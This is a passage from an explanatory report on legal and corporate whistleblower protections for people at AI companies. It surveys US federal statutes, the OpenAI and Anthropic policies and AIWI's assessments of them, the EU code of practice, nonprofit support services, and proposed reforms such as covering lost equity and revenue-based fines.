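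3. If the inspector general does not find it credible or does not pass it on accurately, the employee can contact the committees directly, but must first notify the agency and follow its instructions on security.

An urgent concern can be a serious violation of law or a serious problem in running an intelligence activity, but not a disagreement about policy. An engineer may have an urgent concern if they find that a targeting model confuses ambulances with military trucks, but not if they simply think the military should not use AI for targeting. Other rules forbid retaliation, but intelligence contractors must generally rely on reviews by inspectors general and cannot sue.

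Section 4701 could also protect people who never see a classified document. It does not expressly require the danger to public health or safety to come from the defense contract, and a similar law covers contractors for civilian agencies. If the employer has a federal contract, the engineer in the second case might therefore have a federal claim after telling Congress about a danger that breaks no law. But a court might decide that the danger must be connected to the contract, and some AI companies work for the Pentagon under flexible agreements that the law may not cover.

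### What companies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. It now covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology might cause harm, including concerns about weak safeguards and gaps in testing, even if no law has been broken. OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against people who go to regulators or Congress, and does not require them to tell the company first.

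OpenAI acknowledges reports of misconduct within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days. Safety concerns follow a different process, in which the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can send the concern to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee, but OpenAI says the process is not a formal investigation. The two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach had already reached the decision-makers. Under this process, the compliance team could have concluded that the right people had considered their warning and closed the matter.

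The policy is also relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. It lists "using non-approved communication channels" as misconduct, so the rule on apps predates the Hugging Face investigation. That weakens the argument that the rules were still being written, at least for Signal. But the policy doesn't specify what employees assigned to work with an evaluator may tell them, and it doesn't include evaluators among the outside authorities staff are free to report to.

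AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company and finds that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It also warns that an internal policy does not usually create rights that an employee can enforce in court, and that this one leaves out the monthly updates SB 53 requires. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Because most whistleblowers report internally first, this figure doesn't show that telling a manager is riskier than telling a regulator.

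Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public commitments on catastrophic risk. Other violations fall under policies that Anthropic had not published. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through an outside platform. Reports go to the executive responsible for the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the system works, a commitment that AIWI said no other frontier company had made publicly.

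Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, xAI said it had a policy that was not public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai chose not to answer. The Information reports that one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter to AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies.

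Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI make a broader promise. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, commit not to retaliate against anyone who gives "competent authorities" work-related information about systemic risks. These risks include large-scale manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information but does not have to identify a violation or predict 50 deaths. Signatories must also tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year.

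As written, this promise would help both the engineer and the contractor, but Meta has not signed the code that contains it. The AI Office oversees the code, and an employee in California probably could not sue over the promise. It is also unclear whether California's attorney general would count as a competent authority under a European code.

### Help from lawyers and support groups

An independent lawyer, unlike the company's own, can tell an employee which of these rules apply before anyone at the company learns of the concern. AIWI recommends independent legal advice before raising a high-stakes concern, even internally, and lists lawyers who work for free.

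But lawyers may not know whether a test result is alarming. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously question independent experts they help choose. Users must not reveal confidential information, so the experts can explain whether a type of behavior is dangerous but cannot check the company's data. A very specific question might also reveal who asked it. AIWI separately offers grants to help with legal defense costs, which can keep a case going but don't restore a visa or replace several years of equity.

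Psst, another nonprofit, offers an encrypted digital "safe" where people can store information, ask for legal help, or choose to be contacted only if someone else raises a similar concern. The last option addresses a problem that Wilson and colleagues describe at Boeing, where employees who had each seen safety hazards did not know about one another and could not present a complete account. But a match may come too late or never, and giving confidential material to a private organization may itself breach an employee's contract.

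The Signals Network gives whistleblowers legal, psychological and other help, and has written a guide for technology workers in Ireland. Whistleblower Aid, an American legal nonprofit that represented Frances Haugen, helps clients take information to the authorities lawfully. Neither organization can help everyone who asks or extend legal protection to a disclosure the law doesn't cover. Koivula and Koch note that even the EU Directive can protect only individuals who help a whistleblower, not support organizations.

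### Proposals for closing the gaps

In their July 2026 guide, Ganz and Koch propose protecting reports of any danger to public safety, health or national security, however it arises. That would cover the engineer in the second case. Officials would have to sort through more reports, and courts would face the uncertainty that business groups objected to in SB 53. New York's courts already apply a similar test, so the idea is workable, though they have applied it to few AI disputes.

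The guide would also cover contractors, board members, job applicants and employees of evaluation organizations. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that a finding of serious risk is not necessarily a trade secret, and that there are few known cases of whistleblowers revealing one. The second point is weak evidence, since few AI staff have blown the whistle, but a law can limit such disclosures to the authorities, as supporters of official channels propose. Companies may also change their minds. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had originally opposed the law.

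Ganz and Koch make two further proposals that could cause trouble in combination. They want every state to protect warnings that employees give as part of their jobs, and they want the law to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. Safety researchers routinely raise risks, so the company would start at a disadvantage in almost any dispute over dismissing one. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting the company rebut the presumption with records made before the report, or by applying it only to concerns that the employee had formally escalated.

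The guide recommends that the law define compensation to include lost equity. Courts would need to estimate what shares in a private company were worth and how long the employee would have stayed. They make similar estimates in other employment cases, and excluding equity would leave out about half of an engineer's pay.

Ganz and Koch propose letting whistleblowers stay in the country temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe their allegations. California cannot do this by itself, because Congress controls immigration. Some workers might make weak allegations to stay longer, and permission to stay would be of limited use to whistleblowers who could not work. Congress could address both problems by requiring an early review of the evidence and granting temporary work permits to whistleblowers whose evidence passes.

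The guide also proposes criminal penalties for managers who retaliate and fines based on a company's revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a fine of 0.1 percent would be $5 million, or 500 times California's current maximum penalty. Criminal penalties are harder to justify when the evidence of motive is mixed, as it often is, and fear of prosecution might make managers keep an employee who really had mishandled secrets. Larger fines would deter companies without exposing individual managers to prosecution.

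These changes would help little if the officials who receive a report can't understand it. Ganz and Koch want agencies to have technical experts and deadlines for responding, but experts are expensive. California's Department of Justice expected to need $2 million a year for eight more staff. That is $250,000 per person, including overhead, which is less than half the median pay reported by Anthropic's engineers. The state could borrow specialists from universities or pay evaluators for advice, but it would have to check whether they also worked for the company under investigation.
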